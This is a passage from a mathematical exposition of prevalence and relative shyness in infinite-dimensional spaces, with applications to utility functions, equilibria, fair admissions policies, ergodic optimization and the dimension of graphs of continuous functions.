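The increasing functions in C[0,1] cause a further difficulty. By a theorem of Jordan, the smallest affine subspace containing them is the set of continuous functions of bounded variation. This subspace is not complete in the sup distance, and the proof that countable unions of shy sets are shy relies on completeness. Its completion is C[0,1], where the increasing functions are shy.

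### Witnesses inside the set

Anderson and Zame look for witnesses inside the convex set instead of measuring it from outside. Shannon and Zame (1999), in *Quadratic Concavity and Determinacy of Equilibrium*, state the definition, which was then still in a working paper. Let C be a convex subset of a topological vector space X (one in which addition and scalar multiplication are continuous), and suppose that a complete metric gives the topology of C. For a point c of C and a number δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1, the points

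(1 − δ)c + δa, with a in C,

form a copy of C shrunk towards c. The copy lies inside C because C is convex. A universally measurable subset E of C is relatively shy if, for every c in C, every δ and every neighbourhood U of c, there is a probability measure μ with compact support such that

1. the support of μ lies both in U and in the copy of C shrunk towards c by the factor δ, and
2. μ(E + v) = 0 for every v in X.

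Any subset of such a set E is also relatively shy, and a subset of C is relatively prevalent if the rest of C is relatively shy.

The second condition is familiar from the definition of ordinary shyness. The first ensures that C is not relatively shy in itself, because a measure supported inside C gives C probability one. For the same reason, the part of C inside a ball around one of its points is not relatively shy, so a relatively prevalent set has members arbitrarily close to every point of C. Relative prevalence can therefore be used to study some sets of utility functions that are shy in C[0,1]. For example, the functions with values in [0,1] and Lipschitz constant at most 1 form a compact convex set that is shy in C[0,1] but can serve as C.

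It is enough to find witnesses near a single point, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes in its account of Anderson and Zame's results. A witness near c is the distribution of (1 − δ)c + δa for some random a in C. Replacing c with another point c′ gives (1 − δ)c′ + δa, which shifts the distribution by the fixed vector (1 − δ)(c′ − c). A translate of a witness is also a witness, and this one lies in the copy of C shrunk towards c′. We can bring it as close to c′ as we like by making δ small.

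The link between shyness and probability also holds inside C, by the same calculation. If a utility function u is drawn from any prior on C and replaced by (1 − δ)u + δa, with a drawn independently of u, then for each fixed u the result has the distribution of a translated witness, so it belongs to E with probability zero. When C is the set of increasing functions, the new function is still increasing, so every prior on increasing utility functions is arbitrarily close to another such prior under which E has probability zero. In C[0,1] the corresponding argument adds a random error, which might make an increasing function decrease somewhere.

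Weighted averages also solve the problem of countable unions. Suppose that C is a closed set in a Banach space and that E₁, E₂, E₃, … are relatively shy. For each n, let δₙ = δ/2ⁿ and choose a random aₙ in C so that (1 − δₙ)c + δₙaₙ is a witness for Eₙ within distance 1/2ⁿ of c. Draw the aₙ independently and form

(1 − δ)c + δ(a₁/2 + a₂/4 + a₃/8 + …).

The sum converges, and its limit is in C because C is closed and convex. For each n, if we fix every term except aₙ, the sum has the distribution of a translate of the nth witness, so it lies in Eₙ with probability zero. The proof uses witnesses in smaller and smaller copies of C, which is why the definition requires one in every copy. We can bring the new witness as close to c as we like by choosing the others close enough to c. Anderson and Zame prove the general case, in which C has a complete metric but need not be closed.

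The other properties carry over with small changes. Translating a relatively prevalent subset of C by v gives a relatively prevalent subset of C + v, not of C. If C is a convex subset of Rⁿ with nonempty interior, its relatively shy subsets are exactly those of Lebesgue measure zero. For example, in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, Patty and Penn (2025) ask how often the best way to induce effort is also the most accurate way to reward it. They prove their result for families of cost distributions with k parameters, so their "almost always" refers to Lebesgue measure on the possible parameter values.

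### Finitely shy sets

Anderson and Zame also give a simpler definition that uses probes. A universally measurable subset E of C is finitely shy in C if there is a finite-dimensional subspace V of X such that

1. some translate of C meets V in a set of positive Lebesgue measure, and
2. every translate of E meets V in a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

Every finitely shy set is relatively shy. By the first condition, some slice of C parallel to V has positive volume. The slice is convex, so it contains a ball of the same dimension as V, with centre c. The uniform distribution on a small enough ball around c in the slice is a witness at c, and relative shyness only needs to be checked at one point.

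Shannon and Zame omit the first condition from their statement of the definition, although they check it in their proof. The condition is essential because without it the set of all increasing functions would be finitely shy in itself, with the multiples of a continuous function of infinite variation as a probe.

Now let C be the set of increasing continuous functions on [0,1], and let E be the set of those that are constant on some interval. An agent whose utility function is in E is indifferent to extra cake over some range of shares. For each interval with rational endpoints, the functions in C that are constant on that interval form a closed set. E is the union of these countably many closed sets, so it is Borel. The probe is the line of functions tx. The first condition holds because tx is increasing for every t ≥ 0.

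For the second, let g be any continuous function, increasing or not. If g + tx is constant on an interval, then g has slope −t there. Since g cannot have two different slopes on the same interval, the intervals for different values of t share at most an endpoint. Each interval has a rational number in its interior, and there are only countably many rationals. So g + tx is constant on some interval for only countably many t, and the set of such t has length zero.

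E is therefore finitely shy, and almost every increasing utility function is strictly increasing. Near an increasing function c, the distribution of c + δtx, with t uniform on [0,1], is a witness of the kind the longer definition requires. The function c + δtx equals (1 − δ)c + δ(c + tx), and c + tx is increasing, so c + δtx lies in the copy of C shrunk towards c.

Almost every concave utility function is likewise strictly concave. The probe consists of the multiples of −x², and for any function g, g − tx² is linear on some interval for only countably many t. An agent whose utility function is linear over a range of outcomes is risk-neutral within that range, so in this sense almost every risk-averse agent is strictly risk-averse over every range of outcomes.

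### Faces and countable unions

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, prove a lemma that covers many such cases. A face of C is a convex subset F such that whenever a point of F lies strictly between two points of C, both of those points belong to F. For example, the edges of a triangle are faces. In the set of increasing functions, those that are constant on [1/3, 1/2] form a face, because the average of two increasing functions is constant there only if both are. Under the lemma, any face of C other than C itself is finitely shy in C if it is a Borel set and the topology satisfies a mild condition that holds in every Banach space.

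For the proof, choose f in F and g in C but not in F, and take the line of multiples of g − f as the probe. The segment from f to g lies in C, so the first condition holds. Suppose that a line in this direction met F in two points, f₁ and f₂, with f₁ = f₂ + s(g − f) for some s > 0. Rearranging gives

(f₁ + sf)/(1 + s) = (f₂ + sg)/(1 + s).

The left side is an average of two points of F, so it belongs to F. The right side lies strictly between f₂ and g, so g would have to belong to F too, which contradicts the choice of g. Every translate of F therefore meets the probe in at most one point.

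We can apply the lemma to each interval with rational endpoints, which gives countably many finitely shy sets of increasing functions. We can then conclude only that their union is relatively shy. The direct argument showed more because the same function x worked for all the intervals.

A finite union of finitely shy sets is finitely shy. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) relies on this fact for ties between actions, where each pair of actions has its own set of exceptional utility functions. Anderson and Zame point out that a countable union of finitely shy sets need not be finitely shy.

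To see how it can fail, let C be the whole space of sequences f₁, f₂, f₃, …, where fₙ is a continuously differentiable map from the n-dimensional unit cube to Rⁿ⁺¹. Let Eₙ be the set of sequences for which fₙ is zero somewhere. If we add a constant vector b to fₙ, the sum is zero somewhere only if −b is a value of fₙ. The set of values of fₙ has zero volume in Rⁿ⁺¹, so Eₙ is finitely shy, with the (n + 1)-dimensional space of constant vectors as a probe.

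No probe works for the union of the Eₙ. Suppose that k sequences span one, and let h₁, …, hₖ be their kth terms. Choose

fₖ(x) = −x₁h₁(x) − … − xₖhₖ(x).

Adding t₁h₁ + … + tₖhₖ gives a map that is zero at x = (t₁, …, tₖ). This happens for every (t₁, …, tₖ) in the k-dimensional unit cube, so the set of exceptional coefficients has volume at least 1 instead of zero. The union is still shy, by the countable union theorem.

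### Choosing a probe that fits the set

When C is not a vector space, the probe must be chosen so that, starting from some point of C, it meets C in a set of positive measure. Shannon and Zame do this in their main application, an economy with m consumers and possibly infinitely many commodities. The total supply of every good is fixed, and C is the set of ways to divide it so that nobody starts with nothing. A perturbation must not change the total or leave anyone with a negative amount. Their probe consists of transfers between consumers, in which consumer i receives αᵢ times an equal share of the total supply and α₁ + … + αₘ = 0. Starting from equal division, every transfer with all αᵢ > −1 leaves each consumer with something, so C has positive measure along this (m − 1)-dimensional probe.

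Shannon and Zame then prove that almost every division leads to finitely many competitive equilibria, which vary continuously with the division. One of their assumptions rules out perfect substitutes. They use Sard's theorem for Lipschitz functions to show that, from any starting point, the transfers for which the conclusion fails have measure zero. Shannon's *A prevalent transversality theorem for Lipschitz functions* (2006) gives a more general tool for systems of n equations in n unknowns whose parameters range over a convex set, possibly infinite-dimensional. Anderson and Zame's own applications include games with a continuum of actions, where the parameters are the players' payoff functions.

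## What has been proved about almost every utility or reward function

Indifference between two particular outcomes is the easiest property to exclude. The argument for the shares 1/3 and 1/2 works for any two different outcomes a and b, using any continuous function w with w(a) ≠ w(b) to span the probe. More generally, Hunt and colleagues noted that every proper subspace is shy, and the continuous utility functions with u(a) = u(b) form a closed proper subspace. Almost every continuous utility function therefore assigns different values to a and b, although the result does not establish which value is higher.

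For any two different lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), almost every utility function also gives them different expected utilities. Some continuous function has different expected values under the two lotteries, so the utility functions that give them equal expected utility again form a proper closed subspace. The countable union theorem then implies that, for any fixed countable list of different lotteries, almost every utility function ranks the whole list without ties.

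A continuous function that both rises and falls must have some ties, but we can still rule out ties for the highest value for almost every function. The countable union theorem is not enough to prove this, because uncountably many pairs of outcomes could tie.

### A single best outcome

Almost every continuous utility function on [0,1] has exactly one best outcome. The probe is the line of functions tx:

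1. Let f be any continuous function, and let M(t) be the largest value of f(x) + tx over all shares x. For each fixed x, f(x) + tx is a straight line when plotted against t. M is the maximum of all these lines, so it is convex.
2. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so it can jump at only countably many points. Everywhere else, M has a derivative.
3. Suppose that x* is a best outcome for f + tx at some particular t. The line with height f(x*) + sx* at each s touches the graph of M at s = t and never rises above it. If M has a derivative at t, this line must be the tangent there, so x* = M′(t).
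4. Since M′(t) is a single number, f + tx has only one best outcome wherever M is differentiable. It has two or more for only countably many t, and a countable set has length zero.

The exceptions form a Borel set because they are a countable union of closed sets. Each closed set consists of the functions that reach their overall maximum in both of two given disjoint closed intervals with rational endpoints. Adding tx to a concave function leaves it concave, so the same probe shows that almost every concave utility function, in the relative sense, has a single best outcome.

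For example, f(x) = −(x − 0.25)²(x − 0.75)² has two best shares, 0.25 and 0.75, both with utility 0. Suppose we add tx with t > 0. Replacing a share x below 1/2 with 1 − x leaves f unchanged and increases tx, so the best share lies in the upper half of the interval, where f + tx has a single peak. At t = 0.01 the best share is about 0.768, and at t = −0.01 it is about 0.232. Two shares tie for best only at t = 0, where the slope of M jumps from 0.25 to 0.75.

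For any f, the slope of M jumps at t by the distance between the smallest and the largest best share. The slope lies between 0 and 1, so the jumps add up to at most 1. The smallest and largest best shares can therefore be 0.1 or more apart at no more than ten values of t.

The exceptions are rarer than shyness requires. If I and J are disjoint closed intervals, with I to the left of J, then as t increases, the maximum of f + tx on J gains on the maximum on I at a rate no smaller than the gap between the intervals, so the best shares in the two intervals are equally good for exactly one t. The functions for which they are equally good form a hypersurface that every line in the direction x crosses exactly once, and countably many such hypersurfaces cover all the exceptions. Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) use this kind of argument to prove a more general theorem in *Typical Uniqueness in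 Ergodic Optimization*. They note that sets covered by countably many hypersurfaces are among the smallest in a standard hierarchy of negligible sets, while the shy sets are the largest class in it.

The theorem excludes exact ties but not near ties. For some utility functions, the best share below 0.4 and the best share above 0.6 differ in utility by less than 0.01. The set of these functions contains the ball of radius 0.004 around the example above, so it is not shy.

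### Other sets of outcomes, and menus of lotteries

The function x works as a probe because it takes a different value at every share. On a circle of outcomes, no single function can do the job. Let g be any continuous function on the circle that is not constant, and let f = −g²/2. Then

f + tg = t²/2 − (g − t)²/2,

which is largest wherever g = t. A continuous function on a circle takes every value strictly between its minimum and its maximum at least twice, once on each of the arcs between them. So f + tg has at least two best outcomes for a whole interval of values of t. Two functions are enough, however. If we add s·cos θ + t·sin θ, the maximum is a convex function of s and t, which is differentiable outside a set of zero area, and its two partial derivatives give the coordinates of the best outcome.

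The argument extends to any compact metric space of outcomes. Such a space has a sequence of continuous functions g₁, g₂, … that separate points, meaning that for any two different outcomes at least one gₙ takes different values. The distances to the points of a countable dense set are an example. For each n, the steps above with gₙ in place of x show that for almost every f, all the best outcomes have the same value of gₙ. By the countable union theorem, almost every f has this property for every n at once. Since the gₙ separate points, such an f has only one best outcome.

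Morris (2020), in *Prevalent uniqueness in ergodic optimisation*, uses this argument for measures instead of outcomes, and it also applies to an agent choosing from a fixed menu of lotteries. The menu must be compact, with lotteries converging when the expected value of every continuous function converges. Replacing gₙ(x) with the expected value of gₙ shows that all the best lotteries on the menu give gₙ the same expected value. But it is no longer enough for the gₙ to separate points. The function x separates shares of a cake, yet getting half for certain and flipping a coin for the whole cake both give an expected share of 1/2. If the gₙ are dense in the space of continuous functions, lotteries that give every gₙ the same expected value are identical. So for any compact menu, almost every utility function has exactly one best lottery.

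### Equilibria and other coincidences

Anderson and Zame apply their relative notion of prevalence to games in which each player has a continuum of actions and the payoffs are smooth. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses one action, and no player can gain by changing action alone. They prove that almost every such game has finitely many pure equilibria, and that the "non-vertex" equilibria are Pareto inefficient, meaning some other combination of actions would benefit some player and harm none.

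With two players, a short argument shows why. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0,1], and the payoffs u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) are twice continuously differentiable. At an equilibrium with both actions strictly between 0 and 1,

∂u₁/∂x = 0 and ∂u₂/∂y = 0.

If we add αx to the first payoff and βy to the second, the two derivatives must equal −α and −β instead of zero. By Sard's theorem, for almost every pair (α, β) the solutions of these two equations in two unknowns are isolated, and there are finitely many of them because the square is compact. If one player chooses 0 or 1, one equation in one unknown remains, and the same reasoning applies. If both do, there are only four possibilities.

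The inefficiency can be explained by counting equations. At an interior equilibrium, the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to their own action is zero. Suppose that each payoff also changes with the other player's action, so that ∂u₁/∂y and ∂u₂/∂x are both nonzero. If both players change their actions by a small enough amount ε in the direction that helps the other, each gains an amount proportional to ε from the other's move and loses at most an amount proportional to ε² from their own, so both are better off. An efficient interior equilibrium would therefore also need at least one of these cross derivatives to be zero, which gives three equations in the two unknowns x and y. As x and y vary, the values of the three derivatives form a set of zero volume in R³, so if we add linear terms to the payoffs, almost every choice of their coefficients leaves the three equations without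 a solution.

*Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization* compares maximising expected vote share with maximising the probability of victory, for a candidate in an election with more than two voters whose votes are uncertain. Each voter has a smooth function that gives the probability of voting for the candidate at each policy. The paper fixes a policy in the interior of the policy space and considers the profiles of these functions for which that policy meets the first- and second-order conditions for maximising expected vote share. Among these profiles, those for which the policy also meets the first- and second-order conditions for maximising the probability of victory are finitely shy. The theorem of Patty and Penn on compliance and accuracy has the same form. In both cases the two aims almost always lead to different choices, but the theorems don't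 bound how far apart the choices are or how much an agent would lose by pursuing the wrong aim.

### Fair admissions policies

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* applies prevalence to fairness. In the paper's main example, a college can admit at most a fraction b of its applicants. It knows each applicant's test score and race, and a policy assigns a probability of admission to each combination of the two. A utility function u gives the value of admitting an applicant with given characteristics. Here, u is the applicant's chance of graduating plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 for members of one racial group, and decision makers can disagree about λ.

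The general theorem allows any family of utility functions that agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the budget has higher expected utility under every function in the family. The theorem keeps the family fixed, and "almost every" refers to the joint distribution of applicants' characteristics and outcomes, not to the utility functions. The proof needs relative shyness because distributions form a convex set rather than a vector space.

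One of the fairness criteria is counterfactual equalized odds. Among the applicants who would graduate if admitted, the admission rate must be the same for every racial group, and likewise among those who would not graduate. For almost every distribution under which utility has a density, every policy that meets this criterion is strongly Pareto dominated. The proof has three parts:

1. An efficient policy admits applicants above some utility threshold, which can differ between groups. Equal admission rates among those who would graduate make the threshold for one group determine the others, and the budget then fixes them all. So for almost every distribution, at most one fair policy can be efficient.
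2. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* then perturbs the distribution only among those who would not graduate, moving some of them from one side of a threshold to the other. This leaves the candidate policy unchanged but alters the admission rates that the criterion requires to be equal. They remain equal only for a set of perturbations of measure zero.
3. These perturbations play the role of a probe. Because the argument works around any distribution, the distributions that permit a fair and efficient policy are relatively shy.

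The paper proves the same conclusion for two other criteria, subject to some conditions on the groups. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who share the same potential outcomes, both if admitted and if rejected, and the same values of some chosen characteristics. Path-specific fairness requires that average decisions stay the same when race is hypothetically changed along chosen causal routes, such as its effect on test scores through educational opportunity. The conclusion does not extend to counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that the same proportion of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. The paper shows that policies that meet this criterion are dominated when graduation probabilities follow certain beta distributions, but in general an efficient policy can meet it.

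An arbitrarily small perturbation can break the equality in step 2, so the theorem puts no lower limit on the loss from requiring fairness. The evidence about the size of that loss comes from a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants and λ = 1/4. For each fairness criterion, some other policy produced more graduates and admitted more applicants from the target group than the best fair policy did. Path-specific fairness had the most drastic effect because it required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability b.

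Someone might also reject the family of utility functions. The family covers people who value graduation and diversity in different proportions, but under each function a policy's value comes only from the applicants it admits. A person who cares about equal admission rates for their own sake has a utility function outside the family and may prefer a dominated policy.

### The best long-run average

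The largest body of work on almost every reward function concerns long-run averages. Suppose a system moves from state x to T(x), then to T(T(x)) and so on, where T is continuous and the states form a compact metric space. A continuous function f gives each state a reward. Ergodic optimization is the study of trajectories with the highest long-run average reward, and researchers in this field usually call f a performance function or a potential.

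For example, let T double each point x of a circle of length 1, so that 0.7 goes to 1.4, which is the same point as 0.4. Let the reward be f(x) = cos(2π(x − 1/2)). The highest reward is 1, at x = 1/2, but the system then moves to 0, where the reward is −1, and stays there. Alternating between 1/3 and 2/3 is better because both points give a reward of 1/2. No trajectory has a higher long-run average.

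An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that T leaves unchanged. It can describe the proportion of time a long trajectory spends in each region. A maximising measure is an invariant measure under which f has the highest expected value, which is the best possible long-run average. The invariant measures form a compact menu of lotteries, so almost every continuous reward function has exactly one maximising measure. Morris proved this, both for the space of continuous functions and for smaller function spaces that are dense in it and have a complete metric. If T fixes every state, all distributions are invariant, and the theorem reduces to the fact that almost every continuous reward function has a unique best outcome.

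Uniqueness also holds when the set of available measures is restricted. *Constrained Ergodic optimization for generic continuous functions* (2022) considers only the measures that give certain other functions prescribed averages, and derives its result from a more abstract theorem of Morris. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result.

### Why the best trajectory is usually periodic

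In numerical experiments in the 1990s, Hunt and Ott found that the best trajectory was usually periodic, repeating the same finite cycle of states. They conjectured that for typical chaotic systems and typical families of smooth reward functions with finitely many parameters, the best trajectory is periodic for Lebesgue-almost every parameter value. Yuan and Hunt later proposed a topological version. Bousch confirmed an early case of Hunt and Ott's conjecture by proving that, for the doubling map with rewards cos(2π(x − t)), the maximising measure is periodic for almost every t.

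Whether the best long-run behaviour is typically periodic depends on how smooth the functions are. For expanding maps such as doubling, which push nearby points apart, each function in a residual set of continuous functions has a unique maximising measure, which gives positive weight to every non-empty open set of states. *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (2017) includes this theorem in its survey. A finite cycle misses some of these open sets, so the best long-run behaviour of a topologically typical continuous function is not periodic. The theorem is purely topological and does not cover prevalence. For Lipschitz functions, Contreras showed that those with a periodic optimum contain an open and dense set, so the topologically typical optimum is periodic.

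Bochi and Zhang (2015), in *Ergodic optimization of prevalent super-continuous functions*, proved the first prevalence theorem about periodic optima. Each state in their system is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and T deletes the first symbol. They start by approximating f with a function that depends only on the first n symbols. The 2ⁿ possible blocks of n symbols are the nodes of a finite network, with an arrow from each block to the blocks that can follow it. The long-run average reward of a trajectory in the network is a weighted average of the average rewards on cycles that visit no node twice. At least one of these cycles is therefore as good as any other trajectory, and it repeats after at most 2ⁿ steps.

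If the best cycle for the approximation beats all other cycles by a wide enough margin compared with the approximation error, it is also best for f and for every function sufficiently close to f. Bochi and Zhang call this locking. A function without a locked periodic optimum must therefore have near ties between cycles in its approximation for every n.

Bochi and Zhang break the near ties by adding a random function with infinitely many independent coefficients, rather than using a finite-dimensional probe. For each finite block ω, they take the function that equals 1/2 on sequences beginning with ω0, −1/2 on those beginning with ω1, and 0 elsewhere. They multiply each of these functions by a coefficient drawn uniformly from a small interval around zero, then sum over all blocks. The intervals shrink fast enough for the sum to lie in a compact set. For every original f, the perturbed function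 has a wide enough margin at some n with probability one.

Bochi and Zhang's theorem applies only to functions on which distant symbols have extremely little influence. Let aₙ be the distance between two sequences that first differ at position n. A Lipschitz function can change by at most a constant times aₙ when we change only the symbols from position n onwards. Bochi and Zhang require aₙ₊₁/aₙ to be at most a constant times 2^(−2^(n+2)). If the constant is 1, this bound starts at 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. In the standard metrics, the ratio is a fixed number such as 1/2. The number of cycles in the network grows doubly exponentially with n, so it is hard to ensure that no two cycles nearly tie unless the approximation error shrinks at a similar rate. Ding, Li and Zhang (2023), in *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, weakened the requirement considerably, but their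 result still does not cover the standard metrics.

In *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, Hao, Koval and Li (2026) proved that almost every Lipschitz function has a locked periodic optimum, for sequences over any finite alphabet and for systems that forbid a finite list of blocks. Two ideas let them handle the large number of cycles. They measure the margin between two cycles relative to the distance between them, because cycles that differ in only one symbol have similar averages and need a smaller margin. They also show that a long cycle is unlikely to be the best one if its parts differ. If the first half visits some blocks more often than the second half does, a random perturbation will probably give the halves different averages. Closing the better half into a cycle then gives a higher average than the whole.

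Smooth functions required another method. A real analytic function equals the sum of its Taylor series near every point. In *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*, Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025) proved that if an expanding map of the circle is analytic, then almost every function in suitable spaces of analytic functions has a periodic optimum. They also proved that, among functions with r continuous derivatives, the set of functions with a periodic optimum contains an open and dense set. A third theorem shows that in a topologically generic family with finitely many parameters, the optimum is periodic for Lebesgue-almost every parameter value. This theorem combines the topological and measure-theoretic notions of "almost every" and is close to what Hunt and Ott conjectured.

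| Best long-run behaviour | Reward functions and system | Sense of "typical" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximising measure | Continuous functions, any continuous map | Prevalent and residual | Morris; Jenkinson and colleagues |
| Periodic | Lipschitz functions, sequences with finitely many forbidden blocks | Prevalent and open and dense | Hao and colleagues |
| Periodic | Analytic functions, analytic expanding circle maps | Prevalent | Gao and colleagues |
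| Periodic | Functions with r continuous derivatives, analytic expanding circle maps | Open and dense; almost every parameter in generic families | Gao and colleagues |
| Periodic | Lipschitz functions, expanding maps in general | Open and dense | Contreras |
| Not periodic, with positive weight on every open set | Continuous functions, expanding maps | Residual | *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* |

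The second row has both entries because locking is an open property. Prevalent sets are dense, so, as Bochi and Zhang observe, an open property that is prevalent is also topologically generic. The converse fails because the complement of an open dense set may not be shy.

The periodicity theorems describe what the optimum looks like, but their proofs, like those of the other theorems, work by breaking ties. The cycles are already periodic, and the random perturbation only ensures that one of them is clearly the best, without determining which. In the other theorems too, the exceptional functions or distributions satisfy at least one exact equation, such as two equal maxima, an extra derivative equal to zero or two equal admission rates, and a small perturbation breaks it. The exceptions to a claim such as "the best share is above 1/2" need not satisfy any such equation. The claim holds throughout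 a small ball around a function with a sharp peak at 3/4 and fails throughout a small ball around one with a sharp peak at 1/4, so neither the claim nor its negation can be true of almost every utility function.

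## The case for topological genericity, and where the two notions disagree

To show that a set is shy, we add the same random function to every utility function, so we need a space in which addition makes sense. To define meagre and residual sets, we need only a notion of closeness. For instance, an agent's ranking of the shares of a cake is the set of pairs (x, y) for which the agent likes x at least as much as y. Two rankings are close if every pair in either set lies near some pair in the other. There is no natural way to add two rankings, so shyness does not apply to them directly, but we can still ask whether a set of rankings is meagre. The same is true of smooth maps from a sphere to itself, because we cannot add two points of a sphere.

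Every homeomorphism (a continuous one-to-one map onto another space, with a continuous inverse) also preserves residual sets, because it maps open dense sets to open dense sets. For example, replacing u with u³ is a homeomorphism from C[0,1] to itself, so the cubes of the functions in a residual set also form a residual set. Each u³ ranks the shares exactly as u does. Nonlinear maps do not always preserve prevalence.

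Topological proofs are often shorter too. The proof that almost every utility function has a single best outcome used the slope of a convex function. For the topological version, we only need to write the set of exceptions as a countable union of closed sets and show that each is nowhere dense. Each closed set consists of the functions that reach their overall maximum in both of two disjoint intervals. Adding a small bump over one of the intervals breaks the tie, so the set contains no ball and, being closed, is nowhere dense. This proof is easier because we can choose a different bump for each function, whereas a single witness measure has to work for every translate of the set.

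For many properties the two notions agree, as they do for nowhere differentiability. But they can also disagree completely.

### A residual set of measure zero

For any ε > 0, we can cover the rational numbers with open intervals of total length at most ε. The union G(ε) of these intervals is open, and it is dense because it contains every rational. Let G be the intersection of G(1), G(1/2), G(1/3) and so on. G is residual, since it is a countable intersection of open dense sets, but its length is at most 1/k for every k and therefore zero.

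The example carries over to utility functions. Let S be the set of continuous functions u for which u(1) − u(0), the value of getting the whole cake instead of nothing, belongs to G. For each ε, the functions with u(1) − u(0) in G(ε) form an open dense set, so S is residual. S is also shy, because adding tx to u changes u(1) − u(0) by t, so for any u, u + tx lies in S only for a set of t of length zero. C[0,1] is therefore the union of a shy set, S, and a meagre set, its complement.

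This is the main objection to reading "almost every" topologically. For any given shy set, we can choose a small random error that, when added to a utility function drawn from any prior, puts the result in that set with probability zero. Meagre sets have no such connection with probability. For example, the complement of S is meagre, but if we add tx to a utility function drawn from any prior, with t uniform on a tiny interval, the result lies in that complement with probability one.

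A defender of residual sets could reply that a typical prior gives any given residual set R probability one. Suppose that R is the intersection of open dense sets U₁, U₂, U₃, …, and call two priors close if they give similar expected values to bounded continuous functions. For each n and k, the priors that give Uₙ probability above 1 − 1/k form an open set, which is dense because distributions on finitely many points of Uₙ come arbitrarily close to any prior. So the priors that give R probability one form a residual set. But this reply assumes that topological genericity is the right way to judge priors. On the real line, that standard counts every distribution with a density as untypical, because all of them give G probability zero.

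In 2013 Udayan Darji introduced a topological notion that is closer in form to shyness. A set is Haar-meagre if it lies inside a Borel set B for which there is a continuous map φ from a nonempty compact metric space K into the function space such that φ⁻¹(B + v) is meagre in K for every v in the function space. The map φ takes the place of the witness measure. In Rⁿ the Haar-meagre sets are exactly the meagre sets. In C[0,1] every Haar-meagre set is meagre, but some meagre sets are not Haar-meagre.

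Many of the exceptional sets in earlier proofs are Haar-meagre as well as shy. For example, for any f, f + tx has two or more best outcomes for only countably many t, and a countable subset of an interval is both meagre and of length zero. But the disagreement remains with Haar-meagre sets, because S is shy while its complement is Haar-meagre, as φ(t) = tx on the unit interval shows. The definition also uses translates, so it depends on linear structure, and residual sets are attractive because they do not.

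### The dimension of a graph

S is artificial, but the two notions also disagree about the natural question of how rough the graph of a continuous function on [0,1] usually is.

Dimension is one measure of roughness. Covering a smooth curve of length 1 takes about 1/δ squares of side δ, and covering a filled square of side 1 takes about 1/δ². The exponent of 1/δ, 1 or 2, is the dimension. For the graph of a continuous function the exponent lies between 1 and 2, but it may vary with δ. The lower box dimension is roughly the smallest exponent that keeps recurring as δ shrinks, and the upper box dimension is roughly the largest. The Hausdorff dimension is defined using covering sets of different sizes and is never greater than the lower box dimension.

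For a topologically generic continuous function, the Hausdorff dimension of the graph is 1, a theorem that Bayart and Heurteaux, in *On the Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions*, credit to Mauldin and Williams. A counting argument shows why:

1. Let p be a piecewise linear function whose slopes are at most L in size. Over an interval of length δ, its graph rises or falls by at most Lδ. So L + 4 squares of side δ are enough to cover that part of the graph, both for p and for any function within δ of p.
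2. About (L + 4)/δ squares therefore cover the whole graph. For any exponent s > 1, this is less than 1/δˢ once δ is small enough. With L = 1,000 and s = 1.1, for example, δ = 10⁻³¹ will do.
3. Piecewise linear functions are dense in C[0,1]. So for each n, an open dense set of functions have graphs that fewer than 1/δ^(1+1/n) squares can cover, for some δ < 1/n.
4. The intersection of these sets over all n is residual, and every function in it has a graph of lower box dimension 1 and hence of Hausdorff dimension 1.

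The graph of a prevalent continuous function has Hausdorff dimension 2. Fraser and Hyde proved this in *The Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions* (2011), after others had proved the same result for weaker notions of dimension. According to *Hausdorff and packing dimension of fibers and graphs of prevalent continuous maps* (2014), McClure had proved it for the upper box dimension, and three groups had independently proved it for the lower box dimension.

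Bayart and Heurteaux later gave a proof that also covers functions on other compact sets. It uses a standard test for dimension. A set has Hausdorff dimension at least s if there is a probability distribution on it for which the expected value of 1/(distance)ˢ between two independently drawn points is finite.

1. Let f be any continuous function, and let W be a fractional Brownian motion. This is a random continuous function for which W(x) − W(y) is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |x − y|^α, where we can choose any α between 0 and 1.
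2. Draw x and y uniformly from [0,1] and take the points above them on the graph of f + W. Their heights differ by f(x) − f(y) + W(x) − W(y). Whatever f is, the probability density of this difference is at most a constant times 1/|x − y|^α, so the heights are unlikely to be close.
3. For s > 1, the average of 1/(distance)ˢ over all paths W is therefore at most a constant times |x − y|^(1−s−α). The average of this over x and y is finite when s < 2 − α.
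4. So the graph of f + W has dimension at least 2 − α with probability one. Since f was arbitrary, the distribution of W is a witness for the set of functions whose graphs have a smaller dimension than that.
5. Let α run through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By the countable union theorem, the functions whose graphs have dimension below 2 form a shy set.

Fraser and Hyde use a single random function instead of a sequence. They build a set of positive length from nested intervals, with 3^(3ᵏ) intervals at stage k, and toss a coin for each interval to choose the kth binary digit of the function there. Two points that share an interval at stage 3 but not at stage 4 are less than 10⁻¹² apart, yet the function's values at them are independent uniform draws from the same range of length 1/8.

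Bayart and Heurteaux find the topological result surprising because it seems to make a generic continuous function quite regular, and they doubt that topological genericity is the right notion for this question. But the topologically generic function is not regular, since its graph has lower box dimension 1 and upper box dimension 2, as Fraser and Hyde note. Rapidly oscillating functions and piecewise linear functions are both dense in C[0,1], so the generic function resembles each kind at infinitely many scales. The Hausdorff dimension reflects the smoothest of these scales, which may be as small as the 10⁻³¹ in the example. For a function with a random disturbance of the kind in the proof, 2 is the more informative answer.

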